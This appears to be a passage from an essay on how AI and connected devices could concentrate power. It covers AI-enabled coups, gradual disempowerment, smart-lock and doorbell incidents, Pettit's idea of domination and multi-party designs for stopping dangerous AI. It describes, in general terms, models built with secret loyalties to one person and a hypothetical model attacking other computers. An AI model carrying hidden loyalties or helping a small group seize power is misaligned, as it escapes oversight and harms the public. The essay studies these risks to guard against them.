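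### Ruling without many helpers

A blackout harms supporters and opponents alike, so it is a poor way to govern. Someone who wants lasting power needs to control particular people, which has usually required many helpers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for those helpers.

They start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow failed partly because members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers and officials, whoever controls those systems can replace the people who might refuse. A head of government or the leaders of an AI company could then take power with very little support.

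Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a person or small group seize power. A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which later users would unknowingly carry into the army or the civil service. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup and design weapons. To prevent this, they want developers to train models to refuse such work, outside experts to look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest systems.

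The argument applies only if AI can replace soldiers and officials in large numbers, so it is more relevant to the coming years than to a company with today's smart locks. Human refusal has also been an unreliable protection, since many soldiers have taken part in coups. An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders might be safer than an army of frightened conscripts. But the few people who train it to refuse could later train it to obey, which is why Davidson and colleagues strongly emphasize outside checks.

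### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power gradually, without anyone planning it, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes, because a government that treats them badly may face strikes, emigration or falling tax revenue. If AI does most of the work and the companies that own it pay most of the taxes, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want.

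Competition drives each step. A firm may go bankrupt if it keeps human staff after its rivals have replaced theirs, so even owners who would rather keep their staff may replace them. Economic power can then buy political influence, and new laws can favour further automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system obey its user would not be enough to prevent this, since every user might make a reasonable choice and the result could still be bad for nearly everyone.

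Power over an office building might shift through a series of decisions, none of which looks like a transfer of power. The shift might begin when the owner replaces the caretakers with an AI agent. The caretakers knew how to run the boiler by hand and could refuse to lock out a tenant. A few years later, nobody in the building can do either, and switching off the agent would be expensive.

It is much less certain that this will continue until people have no real influence. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and may own shares or receive public benefits. Cheap AI advice could also help a tenant or a small shop challenge a large company. These protections depend on people voting and using the law while institutions still respond to them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much influence people have, to detect a decline early.

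### What control of homes and workplaces would add

Control of buildings would make it easier to punish particular people. It would not by itself let anyone take over a country, because people can break locks and an army can force doors open.

Suppose a government wants to lock 100,000 opponents out of their homes. If two bailiffs can change the locks at four homes a day, 500 pairs would need 50 days. Neighbours would see them do it, lawyers would have time to react, and any of the thousand bailiffs could refuse. One employee with control of a lock company's cloud and a list of accounts could delete the entry codes in minutes. This doesn't require AI, but an AI model could add to the danger by identifying opponents from people's messages and answering complaints from those locked out, which would otherwise take a large staff.

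A selective lock-out has already happened by mistake. In May 2023 Amazon suspended the account of Brandon Jackson, an engineer in Baltimore, after a delivery driver reported hearing a racist remark from the doorbell. Jackson lost the use of his Echo speakers for about a week. His recordings showed that the doorbell had only played an automatic greeting, and Amazon accepted that he had done nothing wrong. His lights still worked because he had set up local control and another voice assistant, which few households do.

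Home devices can also help the authorities watch people. In July 2022 Amazon told a US senator that it had given police video from Ring doorbells without the owners' consent 11 times so far that year, citing emergencies. That is a small number for a company with millions of doorbells, and an emergency can justify sharing video without consent. The danger would come if a government declared emergencies often or required the company to search every recording for a particular face.

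People may change their behaviour before anyone uses such powers against them. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell by almost a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how widely the US government monitored the internet. The readers had broken no law and nobody had threatened them. Other changes in the news may account for some of the fall, and reading less about terrorism is a much smaller change than giving up political activity. But a tenant whose landlord can cancel the door code has a more direct reason to be careful, and if the landlord never has to use that power, there is no record of a command for a court to examine.

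### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a power to interfere makes people unfree even if its holder never uses it. In *Republicanism* (1997) he gives the example of an enslaved person with a kind master. The master never gives a harsh order but could do so tomorrow, and the enslaved person couldn't prevent it. Pettit calls this domination. Power over other people isn't domination if they can control how its holder uses it, for instance through elections and courts.

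On this view, a tenant whose landlord could turn off the heating at will is less free, even if the flat has always been warm. Giving the tenant a thermostat that the landlord can't override ends that domination, whether or not the tenant ever uses it. The argument therefore supports local overrides even where nobody has complained of abuse.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two other political philosophers, replied that freedom depends on what people can do and how likely someone is to stop them. If the landlord would turn off the heating when the tenant complained about mould, the tenant can't both complain and stay warm, which is already a loss of freedom in the ordinary sense. But if the landlord would leave the heating on whatever the tenant did, they argue, the tenant has lost nothing, and Pettit is calling a harmless power a harm. Pettit answers that, on this view, people could become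 free just by charming the person in charge of them.

The reply works best for a holder whose character is known and stable. But holders of off-switches change, as Futurehome's customers learned when new owners bought the company out of bankruptcy. If a household's devices have ten holders, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of passing to someone who would abuse its power, the chance that at least one passes to such a person is about 10% in a year and 63% in ten years. Someone who cares only about the probability of interference would therefore also want limits on holders who behave well today. Carter and Kramer's point still matters for setting priorities. Limiting a company that could switch off the heating deserves more effort than limiting one that could switch off a decorative lamp.

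### Why the danger may be smaller than it seems

Nobody has yet seized power through household devices, and sceptics can give good reasons for this.

One reason to think this power is less dangerous is that control is divided. The same street may have thermostats from six companies and locks from five others. These companies compete, operate under different governments and have no reason to help each other lock people out. A conspiracy between them would require many people to keep a secret.

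Open misuse is also expensive. CrowdStrike lost about a third of its market value within weeks of its faulty update in 2024, even though the fault was accidental. A thermostat company that deliberately shut off its customers' heat for political reasons might lose all its future sales, and its employees could go to prison. The threat of lost sales does less to deter a government, or a company whose customers can't leave. CrowdStrike's shares recovered within a year, partly because replacing security software on thousands of computers is difficult.

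Courts can stop a company, and sometimes a government. A judge can order a landlord to restore the heating the same day, and the prospect of damages prevents many other abuses. Courts are slower when a case raises new questions or involves national security. The lawsuit against the June 2026 order came eleven days after Anthropic's models went offline.

A household that distrusts its smart speaker can also unplug it, and if enough customers do this, the manufacturer loses its power and its income. This works for anything with a manual alternative, but not for a lock without a keyhole, a boiler that the landlord runs, or an office whose files are all in one account.

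Together these are strong reasons to doubt that an ordinary device company could dominate a country, but they weaken to different degrees when one cloud or AI model serves many brands. Suppose twenty companies each make 5% of a country's smart locks, and fourteen of them use the same cloud. Buyers see twenty competitors, but the cloud company can reach 70% of the locks. A customer who switches brands may still depend on that company, and one who unplugs a lock has to find a replacement from the six brands that don't use its cloud.

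Misuse is also harder to notice if it affects only a few customers of each brand. If every lock failed, it would be on the news within an hour. But if 300 journalists across fourteen brands lose their entry codes on different days, each will probably call their own brand's support line and be told it's a technical fault. The risk of losing customers also deters a cloud company less than it deters a lock brand, since the public blames the brand.

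Courts may find a shared supplier easier to deal with, because one order can restore service for every brand. That advantage disappears if the supplier is abroad, or if it acted because its own government told it to. A large cloud company can also afford better security than fourteen small ones.

### Stopping dangerous AI without creating a new danger

Dividing control makes it harder to abuse, but it can also make a dangerous AI system harder to stop. If a model started attacking other computers, having to get permission from many companies and governments would delay turning it off. People who worry about dangerous AI therefore want a stop that works everywhere within minutes, while people who worry about coups don't want anybody to have that power.

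Both worries can apply to the same switch. A government that could stop every advanced model might exempt its own, which would give it the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. The list of approved organisations that kept or regained access in June 2026 shows that a government can readily combine a stop with exemptions. Banning all exemptions wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an honest government might have good reasons to exempt hospitals or the army.

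Researchers have proposed several ways to divide the power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, suggests that several parties might have to agree before anyone could use large amounts of computing power for risky AI. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, describes chips that work only while they have a valid licence. The table compares these ideas with simpler ones.

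| Who decides | How quickly the AI stops | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company alone | Minutes | It keeps a profitable but dangerous model running |
| A government alone | Hours, if the company obeys | One official can cut off critics or a foreign country |
| The company and a regulator together | Hours | Either can block a stop that people urgently need |
| Any three of five independent bodies | Hours | The same party may appoint or pressure all five |
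| Whoever issues licences for AI chips | When the current licence runs out | The issuer can stop everything by doing nothing |
| One body for 48 hours, then three of five | Minutes | The body repeats short stops, or the others end one too soon |

To illustrate three-of-five control with invented numbers, suppose each of the five bodies has a 90% chance of approving a needed stop and a 5% chance of approving an abusive one. If any one body can act alone, a needed stop is almost certain, but an abusive one has a 23% chance of going through. If three must agree, a needed stop still goes through 99% of the time, and an abusive one only about 0.1% of the time. Requiring all five would nearly eliminate abuse but would block needed stops 41% of the time.

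These figures assume that the five bodies decide independently. If one government appoints them all, the chance of abuse may be close to a single body's 5%. The same could happen if all five took advice from the same AI model. A reasonable group might include a court, a regulator, a body that parliament appoints with opposition votes, and institutions from two other countries. Foreign members make the group harder to capture, though few governments would accept them for models that their own armed forces use.

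The last arrangement in the table seems the most promising, because it allows a fast response without giving anyone lasting control. Its rules should say what happens if the bodies can't agree within 48 hours. The stop could lapse for ordinary customers, so that one absent member can't keep hospitals offline. It could continue for the systems directly involved in the attack, so that a model isn't restarted while it is still attacking computers. The bodies should publish their reasons and apply the stop to the government's own models unless three of the bodies approve an exemption. They should also restart models gradually, because millions of devices reconnecting at once could cause the grid problems described above.

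Local control also reduces the conflict. If doors, heating and machines keep working without the model, whoever holds the off-switch gains little power over the people in the building by threatening to use it. Local control also makes a justified stop easier to order, because nobody has to weigh the danger from the AI against leaving a million homes without heating. Someone who wants a reliable central stop for AI therefore has a reason to support manual controls in ordinary buildings.

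### Criteria for judging a holder

The same questions apply to a manufacturer, a landlord's software supplier, a cloud company or a ministry. Most of the answers come from the same record that was useful for a single household, which shows what each party can reach, who must agree before it acts, and how long its actions take to undo. For this purpose, brands that share a cloud are counted together.

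| Question | Less worrying | More worrying |
|---|---|---|
| How many people can it affect, counting every brand that uses its servers? | One building or a small share of a town | Most homes or firms of some kind in a country |
| How much electrical load can it switch at once? | Far below the regulator's threshold, with random delays | Above the threshold, with no limit in the devices |
| Can it pick out individuals? | It can only stop the whole service, which everyone notices | It can lock out named people and read their data |
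| How many people must take part? | Several, who answer to different employers and can refuse safely | One person, or an automatic system |
| How do people get the function back? | By hand, within minutes | Only from the holder, or after weeks of repairs |
| Who can overrule it? | A court or regulator, before the act or within hours | Nobody, or a body that the holder appoints |
| What else does it control? | Nothing that its critics need | Police, payments, jobs or news as well |

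An adviser shouldn't add these factors up into a score. Wide reach can be offset if people can quickly restore things by hand, as they could in the invented household, but a holder that can affect only 500 people may still be dangerous to them if it employs them, can single out individuals and they can't appeal its decisions. A holder is most dangerous when it can choose its targets, needs nobody's help and is the only one who can undo the act, and it then needs limits even if its record is perfect.

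If each of the invented thermostat maker's 160,000 customer homes had a 3 kW heat pump, the company could switch up to 480 MW, which is above the British threshold of 300 MW but far below continental Europe's 3,000 MW. With half the heat pumps running, the largest sudden change in demand it could cause would be 240 MW. The company is therefore a matter for the energy regulator, though it couldn't black out a continent. It has little political power because it controls only heating. Its customers' main problem is still the 20-day wait for a replacement after a bad update. If a cloud company that also served most of the country's locks and payment terminals bought the business, control of the thermostats would pass to a much more dangerous holder, although nothing in the customers' homes had changed.
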